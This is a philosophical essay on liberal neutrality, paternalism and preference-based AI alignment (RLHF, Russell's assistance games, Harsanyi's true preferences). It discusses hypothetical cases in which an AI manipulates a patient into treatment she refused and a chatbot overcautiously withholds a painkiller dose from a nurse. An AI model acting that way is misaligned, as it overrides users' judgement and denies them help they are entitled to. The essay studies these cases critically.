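# Liberal neutrality and anti-paternalism as reasons to align AI with people's preferences

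## Preferences, values and neutrality: the terms of the dispute

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act reliably in line with what people want or value. A company that builds a chatbot has to decide what to align it with. Since ChatGPT came out in 2022, companies have usually relied heavily on preferences. They show people two answers, ask which is better, and train the system to produce more of the kind people pick. Some researchers think this captures too little of what people care about, and would rather work from structured accounts of human values. One defence of preferences comes from liberal political philosophy. This defence holds that a company whose product advises millions of people should not decide for them what a good life is, and that it can avoid doing so by taking their preferences as they stand. On this view, a structured account of value builds its designers'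 philosophy into the product.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the preference-based practice, which they call "preferentist", and break it into four theses. The first is that people's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences. The second is that rational agents maximise expected utility, which is how much they want each outcome, weighted by how likely it is. The third is that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and the fourth is that aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences taken together. A liberal need not accept all four. A liberal can want AI systems to defer to people's preferences out of respect for their judgement, and still think the first thesis is wrong about how people behave.

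### From a comparison to a training signal

The standard method for training chatbots on human preferences goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. First, developers take a base model, which has learned from a great deal of text to continue any text it is given, and train it on worked examples until it answers questions. Next, raters, usually paid contractors, read a prompt and two answers and mark one as better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model altered to output a single number for any answer. Finally, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human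 feedback, or RLHF. A later method, direct preference optimisation, uses the same comparisons but skips the separate reward model.

Each record is thin. It holds a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and no reasons. To turn such records into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

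Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives to the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that a rater will pick A half the time. If A leads by one point, that rises to about 73%, and if it leads by three points, to about 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward.

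The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change none of them. A high score therefore shows only that raters tend to prefer an answer to the ones it was compared with, not that the answer is good. The same text warns that the scores are underdetermined outside the range of the data, because many reward models could fit the recorded comparisons equally well and still give different scores on a kind of question that no rater saw.

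Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace the Bradley-Terry formula to a model of choice that economists and AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably. With β = 1 and two options, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. The method therefore assumes a rater who has a settled scale of worth and applies it a little unreliably. It treats disagreement between raters the same way. If 73 in 100 prefer answer A, A's fitted score is about one point higher, whether everyone was wavering or two camps held firm opposing views.

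*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that preference data are not ground truth in the way that the labels in a mathematical dataset are. Raters judge under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure. Two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

### How far developers still rely on it

Developers rely less exclusively on preference training than they did in 2023. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "now just one piece of post-training", meaning everything that developers do to a model after its first long pass over text. Much of the recent innovation has been in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program, rather than anyone's preference, determines whether the model solved the mathematics problem or wrote working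 code. Developers still use preference training for what no program can check, such as tone, style and the finer points of what people like in an answer, and Lambert judges that they cannot easily do without it. Advice to someone in a moral crisis also falls into this category.

Developers still gather new comparisons from people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents an open collection of human-annotated preferences across many tasks and languages, and uses it to train two types of reward model. One is trained with a scaled version of the Bradley-Terry method. The other is a newer type, the generative reward model, which writes a critique of an answer before scoring it.

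The other big change is the written specification. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and OpenAI's Model Spec is a comparable document. Anthropic's models use the constitution's principles to critique and revise their own responses during training, so the company does not rely solely on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the document's uses include producing synthetic training data and ranking responses. OpenAI has trained reasoning models by a method called deliberative alignment, in which the model refers to the company's safety policies.

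The two methods are compatible, since a written principle can reach the model as a preference. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, as Lambert explains it, a language model receives a prompt, some principles and two answers, and selects the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely. That selection becomes a comparison record like any other. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers as possible sources of preference labels, and the same formula applies to them all.

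This matters for the liberal defence because a ranking that a machine makes by applying a company's document reflects the company's view of a good answer, and reflects the users' view only if the document does. Outsiders mostly have to guess how much of a commercial model's behaviour comes from each source, because companies keep much of the relevant research private.

### One question, three kinds of input

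A user tells a chatbot that she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what she should do. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, put this case to Americans in a study of how to collect values for AI training. The case shows fairly clearly how much depends on the form in which people can express themselves.

Suppose first that a developer collects preference inputs. In an example from *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a rater sees one answer that recommends keeping the baby and another that recommends an abortion, and ranks the first above the second. The record would be the same whether the rater chose that way from religious conviction, because the second answer sounded cold, or because the instructions seemed to call for it.

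A developer could instead collect values as principles written in ordinary language, with no fixed account of what a value is. People might contribute "pro-life", "pro-choice" or "follow Biblical teachings". A company drafting its own document would probably write something milder, such as an instruction to be helpful. But the instruction does not settle what would help a particular user, so a person or a model has to work that out. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could arguably help by giving the answers, by refusing, or by explaining the concepts without the answers.

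The third possibility is a structured model of value, which fixes in advance what counts as a value and how values relate. Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and allows intimacy. Only intimacy is a value in this sense, because it bears on something the person wants to honour, while being open is a practical condition of eating there.

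Applied to the girl's question, the method asks people what they would attend to in answering her. Participants whose first thought was to tell her not to do it because of the Bible went on, in an interview with a chatbot, to name other things, among them chances for her to consult trusted mentors with more experience of life, and ways of connecting the choice to her own faith and conscience. Another criterion from the study was whether the answer would encourage her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. The researchers call such criteria "attentional policies". A value, in their scheme, is a set of them that people often use together and regard as part of living well. (They then arrange these values in a moral graph, a map of which values participants judged wiser in a given situation.)

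Structured values are still written as words on a card, and a developer could use them to rank answers, so one form can be used to produce another. The three forms differ in what they allow. A ranking can express anything, including a whim, and text can include any sentence, but a structured value must fit a definition. Edelman and colleagues compare this definition to a grammar because it constrains how people express values but leaves open which values they express.

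A large part of the dispute is about whether a grammar of values can be neutral. In a table of possible guides for the chatbot, Klingefjord and colleagues classify "Follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule, not a value. A believer who holds that obedience is part of living well might disagree.

### Perfectionism and paternalism

A conception of the good is a person's view of what makes a life worth living. The girl's presumably gives God a central place, while a friend who thinks religion is a waste of a life has a different one. Liberals worry about two things a powerful institution might do about such views, and the two are easy to confuse.

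Perfectionism holds that some ways of living are objectively better and that institutions may promote them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) distinguishes the view by its claim that people's desire for certain goods, or enjoyment of them, is not what makes them good. A perfectionist need not believe in one best life. Friendship and understanding might both be real goods that nobody can rank against each other, in which case a life built around either would be worth living. But the view implies that some ways of living lack value even when people embrace them fully. A perfectionist developer would ask which answer helps the girl to live well, and would treat raters' preferences as possibly poor evidence of that.

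Paternalism is interfering with or steering people for their own good, in place of their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the person does not consent to it, and the only reason for it is the belief that it will benefit them. Withholding information that someone has a right to is clearly interference, so a developer who trained a chatbot to hide the addresses of clinics from the girl, purely for her own good, would very likely meet all three. Training it to suggest that she talk to an older person she trusts is harder to classify, because she can ignore the suggestion. It resembles what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call a nudge, a way of presenting choices that predictably shifts behaviour without forbidding any option or changing its cost much.

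Paternalism and perfectionism can each exist without the other. Philosophers call paternalism weak if it corrects only people's means, as when the law makes someone wear a seatbelt who already prefers safety to convenience. Strong paternalism also overrides people's ends, and only this version depends on the view that a person's aims in life are mistaken. A perfectionist state, meanwhile, might subsidise an art form because it is excellent, without claiming to know better than its citizens how they should live.

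### Four readings of neutrality

Liberal neutrality is the view that those who hold power over others should not favour one conception of the good over another. Philosophers developed it for states, which can tax and imprison people, and it is an open question how much of it applies to a company with a chatbot. Even for states, it is not obvious what neutrality requires. In his 2012 article *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Alan Patten starts by distinguishing a state's intentions, the policy it adopts, and the policy's effects. One can look for neutrality in each of these.

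Two readings of neutrality concern the state's intentions. Under neutrality of aim, the state must not adopt a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful. Under neutrality of justification, its fundamental reason for a policy must not involve a judgement about the worth of a particular conception. Patten objects that these tests are too permissive. Legislators might establish a state church without knowing whether its teaching is true or claiming that a religious life is better. They might do so only because they expect that tying the state to the majority's religion will raise the government's authority in the eyes of many citizens and make it more effective. Their reasons involve no judgement about the faith's value, so the policy would pass the test of justification. Yet the state would have officially preferred one religion, and most people would call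 that partial.

Patten thinks the policy also passes the test of aim, because the legislators are seeking the social benefit. That is debatable, since they pursue the benefit by promoting one church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible repair, a principle that also forbids the state to promote some permissible conceptions over others as a means to neutral ends.

In a similar commercial case, a developer might find that most users trust a chatbot more when its answers reflect the majority's religion, and train it to give such answers for that reason alone. Users from a minority would have cause to complain, even though the developer has not judged anyone's faith.

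Under neutrality of effects, a policy fails if it makes one conception of the good more successful than its rivals, relative to some suitable baseline, and the state does nothing to offset this. Success can mean winning more adherents or being easier to live by. The state church fails this test, but so does almost every other policy. Even basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to survive, because people are free to leave them, and liberals do not think anyone is owed compensation for that.

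Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires the policy itself to accommodate rival conceptions equally. If the state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival one at 25%, it treats the two ways of life unequally, even if it has no view on their merits and the tax changes nobody's allegiance. By contrast, suppose a town opens a field to any group that signs up. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want cricket to make up a game. The effects are unequal, but the town has treated both groups equally by giving them the same right to use the field.

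Patten argues that the state has a weighty reason to treat conceptions of the good equally, though other important reasons can outweigh it. This reason rests on the value of people having a fair opportunity to pursue the conception they actually hold, and Patten grants that this value is not neutral. The state therefore owes no neutrality to conceptions hostile to other people's self-determination.

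Carried over to an AI developer, the four readings ask for rather different things:

- Neutrality of aim would ask the developer not to train a model in order to make its users more devout, more secular, or more attached to any other particular way of life.
- Neutrality of justification would ask that the developer be able to defend every choice in training, from the raters' instructions to the written principles, without claiming that one way of life is better than another.
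- Neutrality of effects would ask the developer to find out whether the model, once in use, makes some ways of life more popular or easier to lead than others, and to offset the difference.
- Neutrality of treatment would ask that the girl who wants counsel from within her faith and the girl who wants none of it get equally careful and well-informed help, whatever either of them then decides.

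## The case for preferences: neutrality and respect for people's own judgement

People who defend preferences on liberal grounds usually give two reasons. Following preferences lets a developer avoid taking sides between devout and secular users, or between people who live for their work and people who put leisure first. It also lets the developer avoid telling any user that she is wrong about her own life. These reasons need separate defences, because a developer can be neutral between users without respecting each user's judgement, and vice versa.

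### The argument from neutrality

The first defence has four premises:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good, and discussion does not bring them to agree.
2. AI developers hold great power over the people who use their systems.
3. Those who hold great power over others should not rest their use of it on a conception of the good that those others could reasonably reject.
4. A developer who trains a system on preferences does not have to choose a conception of the good, whereas a developer who trains it on a theory of value does.

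The conclusion is that developers should align AI systems with preferences and not with a theory of value.

The philosopher Charles Larmore has written at length about the disagreement in premise 1. People expect honest inquiry to bring them closer together on many subjects, but on the meaning of life, Larmore writes in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism* (1999), "the more we talk, the more we disagree". He traces this realisation to the religious wars of early modern Europe, when many people concluded that they would keep disagreeing about the true faith even with the best intentions. By reasonable people he means those who think and talk in good faith, using the ordinary capacities of reason. Their disagreement doesn't imply that every view is equally true. A Catholic can be sure that her faith is true and still accept that a reasonable person might reject it.

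The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the idea in premise 3 its starkest form, though he applied it only to governments. In *Liberalism*, Dworkin (1978) held that political decisions should be, as far as possible, "independent of any particular conception of the good life". He argued that a government must treat its citizens as equals, and that it fails to do so if it prefers some citizens' conception of the good to others', whether because officials judge that conception superior or because more people hold it. That is awkward for a developer who simply trains a chatbot to give the answers most raters like, since the chatbot could then favour the majority's way of life just because more people share it.

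Larmore bases neutrality on respect for persons. People can think and act on reasons. A state that secures obedience by threats alone uses this ability only to get its way, by giving people good reason to fear punishment. The people who impose a rule presumably satisfied themselves that it made sense, and they owe the same to everyone else. So respect, as Larmore understands it, requires that a coercive rule be as justifiable to the people it binds as to the people who impose it. Since reasonable people disagree about the good life, a rule that depends on one view of it will not meet that standard. Larmore grants that respect is itself a moral commitment. He describes it as "what impels us to look for common ground at all", rather than as part of the common ground that liberals happen to find.

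In *Ronald Dworkin, Religion, and Neutrality*, Koppelman (2014) complains that Dworkin said almost nothing in defence of neutrality and never answered the critics of what he did say. Koppelman thinks people have several different reasons for keeping government out of a question. They may think that many ways of life are good, that the government's project would fail, that officials would get the answer wrong, or that the issue would start a destructive quarrel. They may also worry that interference harms people's character, or feel that it insults citizens' capacity for free choice. Each reason depends on some view of what is good, and different reasons keep the government out of different things.

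I think the same holds for AI developers.

 

If a company says nothing about theology because its staff don't know the subject, that reason would not apply to nutrition, where the company can consult experts.

Neutrality is also psychologically demanding. A developer who is certain that gambling ruins lives has to set that certainty aside when deciding how a chatbot should talk to gamblers. Ordinary fairness already requires her to give the gamblers' interests the same weight as her own, but under neutrality she must also step back from her own view of what those interests are. Nagel calls this a "higher-order impartiality" in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*. He believes that liberalism depends on it and that it raises serious problems.

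One can also accept the premises about disagreement and power without concluding that AI should be aligned with preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, concludes that developers need a fair way of choosing principles. He thinks this is the task, rather than finding the true moral theory and building it into machines, because people hold many reasonable and conflicting beliefs about value and he wants to avoid some people imposing their views on others. The neutrality argument counts against a theory of value that designers pick for everyone, but not obviously against principles that people with different conceptions of the good could all endorse.

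### Russell's answer to "whose values?"

The best-known advocate of premise 4 among AI researchers is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Nathan Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, reports an exchange with him. Gardels had written that no single conception of the good life suits all peoples, and asked which values AI should align with. Russell replied that he knew of nobody in the field who wanted to put one universal set of values into a machine, and pointed to a passage in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

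In that passage Russell addresses whose values he plans to put into machines, and what gives a well-off white Western scientist the right to decide. He answers that the word "values" is ambiguous. In everyday speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, value is roughly how desirable something is to someone, and it applies to "anything from pizza to paradise". Russell means the economists' sense, but he would rather talk about preferences, because the word "seems to steer clear of judgmental preconceptions about morality". He thinks putting in values is a mistake that AI researchers should avoid. He proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating the predictions as highly uncertain. A machine could in principle hold a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. Russell does not think this is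 too much to ask, given that Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles.

Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* turns the idea into three design principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell and his colleagues study such machines in "assistance games". In the simplest version, a person knows what she wants, and a robot has to help her get it without knowing what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing she might want and updates these probabilities as it watches her.

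A small calculation shows why such a machine would defer. Suppose there is a 60% chance, by the machine's estimate, that its user would like a plan. The plan is worth 10 to her if she likes it and −10 if she doesn't. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine asks first, and she accepts the plan only if she likes it, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because a rejected plan does her no harm. Asking therefore adds 4. If the machine were already certain that she would like the plan, asking would add nothing. For the same reason, Russell argues, a machine that is unsure of people's preferences has an incentive to let them switch it off.

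This picture is attractive to a liberal, but Russell's main concern is safety. He warns against putting values into AI because they are so hard to get exactly right and mistakes could be catastrophic. On Koppelman's list, this is the argument that those in charge are likely to make mistakes. A developer with good reason to trust a particular theory of value would find it less persuasive, whereas Dworkin and Larmore would object to imposing even a correct theory.

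Russell's proposal also differs from the way companies usually train chatbots, because it has one model per person instead of one reward model fitted to the pooled choices of many raters. Russell's machine would give a devout user help that reflects her own preferences, whereas an ordinary chatbot gives her answers shaped by what raters liked, and the raters may not share her faith. So Russell's reply to "whose values?" is a better defence of personalised systems than of standard preference training.

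Even a perfectly personalised system will sometimes have to choose between people. Russell told Gardels that an AI which maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would follow Chinese preferences where only Chinese people were affected and American preferences where only Americans were, and would have to make trade-offs where both were. He added that a right to life outweighs any religious belief that requires killing someone. Few would disagree, and Patten's neutral state would also refuse to accommodate such a belief. But Russell supplies the right to life and the rule of adding up utilities as moral principles, rather than inferring them from anyone's behaviour. He lists how to combine different people's interests among the open problems.

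### The argument from people's own judgement

Anti-paternalists are concerned with what a developer does to a single user, whatever her conception of the good. They have two quite different reasons for leaving her judgement alone. One is about knowledge:

1. What is good for a person depends on her feelings, circumstances and aims.
2. She usually knows these better than a developer does.
3. A developer who puts its own judgement in place of hers will therefore usually leave her worse off.

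The other is about respect:

1. A competent adult is entitled to decide matters that are properly her own.
2. A developer who puts its judgement in place of hers on such a matter, because it thinks its own is better, treats her as less than competent.
3. Treating her this way wrongs her, even if she ends up better off.

Both lead to the conclusion that an AI system should follow the user's judgement about her own affairs.

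The classic source for the argument from knowledge is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that even the most ordinary person can know her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that when society interferes in purely personal conduct, it probably does so wrongly. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek made a related point about economic planning. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle this week, and is scattered among the people on the spot. No planning office could collect it all, so Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people who have it.

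When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, the developer's staff do not know how much she has saved, how ill her mother is or how she feels on Sunday evenings. She does, though she may not be able to put all of it into words. Hayek admired prices partly because they let people act on what they know without explaining it to anyone, and preferences have the same advantage. Because a record of preferences says little about the reasons behind them, nobody has to justify herself to the developer, though those who want to capture people's values see this lack of detail as a defect.

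However, the raters whose choices trained the chatbot know no more about her savings or her mother than the company does. Mill's and Hayek's reasoning supports deferring to the user when she decides much more strongly than it supports deferring to raters who compared two answers to somebody else's question months earlier.

The argument from knowledge also holds only as long as the user knows better. In the calculation above, the machine gained by asking because the user never misjudged the plan. Suppose instead that she sometimes gets it wrong, turning down plans she would have liked and accepting ones she would not. If she errs in 20% of cases, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, which is still better than the 2 from acting unasked. If she errs in 40%, asking is also worth 2. If the machine estimates that she errs half the time, acting without asking has the higher expected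 value for her. Cass Sunstein has discussed this case of an AI that knows better, and someone who relies only on Mill and Hayek has no objection in principle to the AI going ahead.

Besides appealing to knowledge, Mill thought that a person's own way of arranging her life is best for her partly because it is her own, and he prized individuality. As *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* explains, Larmore thinks that Mill's political principles may be neutral between ways of life but that his justification for them is not, because the value of individuality is itself controversial. Many people think their religion or community made them who they are, and would find it odd to treat it as one option among several. A chatbot built on Mill's ideal might keep nudging such a person to think for herself, whereas one that followed her preferences would help her find out what her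 church teaches if she wanted to know.

The argument from respect does not depend on who is right. For the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, the core of paternalism is substituting one's own judgement or agency for another person's, on a matter within that person's control, because one regards one's own as superior. This is broader than the definition of paternalism as interference with liberty. A developer might train a chatbot to leave out surgery when a user asks for all the ways to treat a bad back, because the developer thinks patients choose surgery too readily. This would not restrict the user's liberty in any obvious way, since she could look up surgery elsewhere, but Shiffrin would still have grounds to call it paternalistic.

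According to the political philosopher Jonathan Quong, a paternalist tries to advance someone's good and is motivated by a negative judgement about her ability to do so herself, even with the relevant information. Suppose a woman asks an AI system about crossing a mountain range alone, and gets a watered-down answer because the developer believes people like her cannot weigh up the risks. Her holiday may be safer as a result, but Quong would say the developer has treated her as if she lacked the capacity to form and pursue her own plans. He thinks free and equal citizens owe it to one another to recognise that capacity. He regards failing to do so as a presumptive wrong, which means a large enough benefit might still justify it.

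Neither philosopher's account requires a developer to do whatever a user asks. Shiffrin defends courts that decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts, because a community need not assist exploitation. On this view, whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on the reason for it, and a court can refuse for this reason without thinking that the victim is incapable of running her life. Similarly, a developer could refuse to let its chatbot draft a ruinous loan agreement because it does not want to take part in exploiting the borrower.

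### Harsanyi's preference autonomy

The economist John Harsanyi gave another reason for deferring to people's preferences. His principle of preference autonomy, set out in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, holds that in deciding what is good or bad for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

Harsanyi was a utilitarian who reached the principle by ruling out two other forms of utilitarianism. One defines a person's good as pleasure and the absence of pain. Harsanyi thought it relied on outdated psychology, because people often care about things other than their own feelings. For example, someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased. The other, which he took from the philosopher G. E. Moore, defines the good as mental states of intrinsic worth, such as those involved in friendship, philosophy or the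 appreciation of art. Harsanyi replied that people plainly want other things too, and that it is hard to see how anyone could prove they ought not to.

One difficulty is that people sometimes want things that are bad for them. Harsanyi accepted this, but thought it could only mean that what a person is now trying to get conflicts with her own preferences at some deeper level. He therefore distinguished manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may reflect false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion, from true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. He thought utilitarians should satisfy people's true preferences, except antisocial ones such as sadism and envy.

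Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. Medicine A would cure him, while B would do almost nothing. Ron's actual preference is for B, but what Harsanyi calls his informed preference is for A. A doctor who explains to Ron how the two medicines differ is helping him get what he wants.

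Drug addiction is a harder case, because an addict may conclude after careful reflection that she would be better off without the drug and still give in whenever the craving comes. Harsanyi accepts her considered judgement as her informed preference, and he also accepts the judgement of an addict who reflects just as carefully and decides to carry on. He mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. A developer who assumed that care for the dying should aim at comfort would have misjudged what Freud wanted.

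This view is more deferential than most theories of well-being, but it still leaves room for the developer's own judgement. Harsanyi himself says that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. He also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's urge to wash her hands all day, or a taste that someone affects because it is fashionable. So a developer that wants to serve true preferences has to estimate what a user would want if she knew more and thought better, and it could easily let its own opinions about what sensible people want influence the estimate. Training only on manifest preferences would avoid that temptation, but it would mean giving Ron the wrong medicine.

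Harsanyi's argument by elimination also depends on his list of alternatives being complete. Gabriel points out that the most widespread accounts of well-being include several goods, such as health, education, social relationships and autonomy, and that disagreement about them is relatively narrow. Someone who accepts such an account can agree with Harsanyi's objections to pleasure and Moore's mental states without accepting that preferences are the only standard left.

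Harsanyi did give weight to people's wish to decide things for themselves. He objected to moral codes that regulate every minute of a person's day, and suggested that free choice has a utility of its own, which he called V. Suppose one action leads to an outcome worth W₁ and another to a worse outcome worth W₂. A traditional utilitarian would permit only the first. Harsanyi would also permit the second, provided that W₂ + V is at least W₁. By the same reasoning, a holiday that a user planned herself could be preferable to a slightly better one that a chatbot planned for her, but a large enough improvement in the holiday would outweigh V. Shiffrin and Quong would object to treating respect this way, because they think a person has a complaint when someone overrides her judgement, however well the holiday turns out.

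### Where the two arguments come apart

In *Humanity Compatible*, Ava Thomas Wright (2023), a philosopher who has criticised Russell's proposal, describes a patient who declines a treatment because she fears the pain, though she knows the treatment would be best for her overall. Wright worries that an AI designed to satisfy the patient's preferences over her whole future life would decide that she "really" wants the treatment, and would force or manipulate her into it. If the patient strongly preferred not to be manipulated, the AI would at best treat her "like a child who refuses to take her medicine".

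An AI that behaved like this could be entirely neutral. It has no theory of the good life, it works from the patient's own ranking of possible futures, and it would do the same for anyone, however they lived. But it would be paternalistic, because it acts on its own judgement of what she wants instead of on her decision. Wright, who follows Kant, would have the AI respect her refusal first, and then help her to overcome her fear. Russell could reply that people generally have strong preferences against being overridden, so his machine would mostly behave as Wright wishes. That prediction seems right, but the disagreement remains, because the machine would still be weighing her consent against her other preferences.

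Ordinary preference training can produce something similar without an elaborate model of the user. Suppose most raters are laypeople who like cautious answers to medical questions, so the chatbot learns to withhold doses and recommend seeing a doctor. A nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller and is advised to consult a professional. The raters' idea of a suitable answer has replaced her judgement about what she needs to know, even though the company has not favoured anyone's conception of the good. If the company keeps the behaviour because it doubts that users can handle the information, Shiffrin and Quong would both have reason to call it paternalistic. That reason would not apply if the company kept the behaviour to avoid helping someone poison others.

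A developer can also take sides without being paternalistic. Suppose the staff of an AI company regard opera as a finer art than rodeo riding. They commission expert examples about opera and carefully test the model's answers about it, but do nothing for rodeo. Opera lovers get excellent help, while rodeo fans get vague, slightly wrong help. The staff don't want to improve the rodeo fans or change their minds; they think opera deserves the effort. This fails neutrality of justification and neutrality of treatment, but the staff have not replaced the rodeo fans' judgement about how to live with their own.

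A liberal who wants both neutrality and respect for people's own judgement has to check for each separately. A developer can treat religions and lifestyles equally without trusting its users, and a chatbot that follows each user's instructions exactly may still serve some users much better than others.

### Does neutrality bind a private company?

Dworkin and Larmore wrote about governments, but premise 2 of the neutrality argument is about companies. Lehning (1990), in *Liberalism and Capabilities*, states explicitly that neutrality governs public relations between persons and the state, not private relations between persons and other institutions. A Catholic publisher may publish only Catholic books, and a vegan restaurant need not serve meat. If neutrality bound every private association, people would have little freedom left to pursue a conception of the good with like-minded people,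 which neutrality is supposed to protect.

The gap is especially clear in Larmore's version of the argument. He considers an association political insofar as it uses purportedly legitimate force to make people comply with its rules. People may disapprove of those who fall short of other moral standards, but only coercive principles need to be justifiable to everyone they bind. Larmore's later essay *Respect for Persons* (2005) describes what people must disregard when they set the terms for living together under the rule of law. A company that makes a chatbot sets no such terms. It cannot fine or imprison users who ignore the chatbot's advice, and they can end the conversation.

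She can also go to a competitor. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Koppelman quotes, imagined a utopia in which people freely join communities built on their own visions of the good life and nobody may impose a vision on anyone else. Applied to AI, this would allow a Catholic chatbot, a Marxist chatbot and a chatbot for people who want strict discipline, each as partial as its makers like. Lehning uses Peter de Marneffe's distinction between a system of laws that is neutral as a whole and one that meets the more demanding standard that every law has a neutral justification. Similarly, a market in chatbots could accommodate many ways of life even if no single chatbot did. If that is what liberals should want, they should direct their demands at the regulators who keep the market open, and individual developers may build in whatever philosophy they like.

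Those who would extend the duty to companies have two main replies, one of which is about scale. A marriage counsellor who leans a little towards reconciliation influences a few dozen couples a year, and other counsellors lean the other way. If a chatbot with the same slight lean advises ten million couples and tips the decision for one in a hundred, it changes 100,000 decisions, all in the same direction. No counsellor, and few governments, could do that through advice alone. Under Bruce Ackerman's formulation of neutrality, also quoted by Koppelman, "the power holder" may not justify a claim by asserting that his conception of the good is better than his fellow citizens'. Ackerman had the liberal state in mind, but someone who thinks the size of the power matters more than its legal form could start from his wording.

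Scale alone probably does not establish the duty, however. A bestselling religious book may change many lives, but liberals do not ask its author to be neutral, because readers know what they are getting and can argue with it. This suggests a narrower extension of Larmore's reasoning. He objects to bare force because it fails to engage people's reason. A chatbot that openly argues for a way of life does engage a user's reason, but it can bypass her reason without force by quietly shaping which options she hears about or how warmly it describes them. On this argument, a private developer has a strong duty not to steer people covertly, but it may hold and express a view of the good if it says so plainly.

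The other reply is that the market is concentrated, and the freedom to leave protects people only if they have somewhere different to go. A few companies train the most capable general-purpose models, and many products with other names run on those models. If these companies used similar raters and wrote similar principles, a user who disliked one chatbot's philosophy might find the same philosophy in the next. Users who never notice a chatbot's philosophical leaning will not leave because of it. Those who do notice may find it hard to switch, because the chatbot may remember years of their conversations, and many people use whatever system their employer or school has chosen.

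How much weight this deserves depends on facts that vary from place to place and could change quickly. The case for requiring neutrality of each company is weak where people can easily choose among chatbots that really differ, or adapt a model to their own community's outlook, but much stronger where one or two systems have become the ordinary way to find information, apply for benefits or get legal advice. Rawls, who did not think that justice consists in satisfying preferences, confined his theory of justice to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its main political and social institutions. An AI system that people could not reasonably do without might come to belong to that structure, whoever owned it. If a government uses a chatbot to deal with citizens, its own duty of neutrality applies directly, even if it bought the system from a private supplier.

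The argument from respect is stronger because it does not depend on the state. Friends, doctors, employers and companies can all treat a competent adult as if she could not run her own life. But consent matters. Someone who signs up for a strict fitness coach and asks it to ignore her excuses has no complaint when it does, since she made that decision herself. An employee may well have grounds for complaint if her firm gave her the same coach with the same settings.

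## The case for structured models of value

Edelman and colleagues consider it a serious defect that a record of people's preferences doesn't include their reasons. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), they propose aligning AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments around them. They think this requires structured models of value, which they call "thick" models.

### What a preference leaves out

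People choose some things because they value them, and others out of habit, on impulse, under pressure or because of an addiction. A preference ordering doesn't distinguish between these reasons. If a woman puts her career ahead of her relationships, her preference ordering is the same whether she is ambitious or her family has pushed her into it. Similarly, a recommendation system that learns from what people watch treats an evening of compulsive scrolling as evidence that the person wanted to scroll.

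This is awkward for a liberal who follows preferences out of respect for people's own judgement. If an app company has spent years teaching its users to check their phones, an AI that defers to the habit is partly deferring to the company. The complaint is strongest where developers infer preferences from behaviour. It is weaker where they ask raters to compare two answers, because a rater is not addicted to either answer, though she may still pick the more flattering one.

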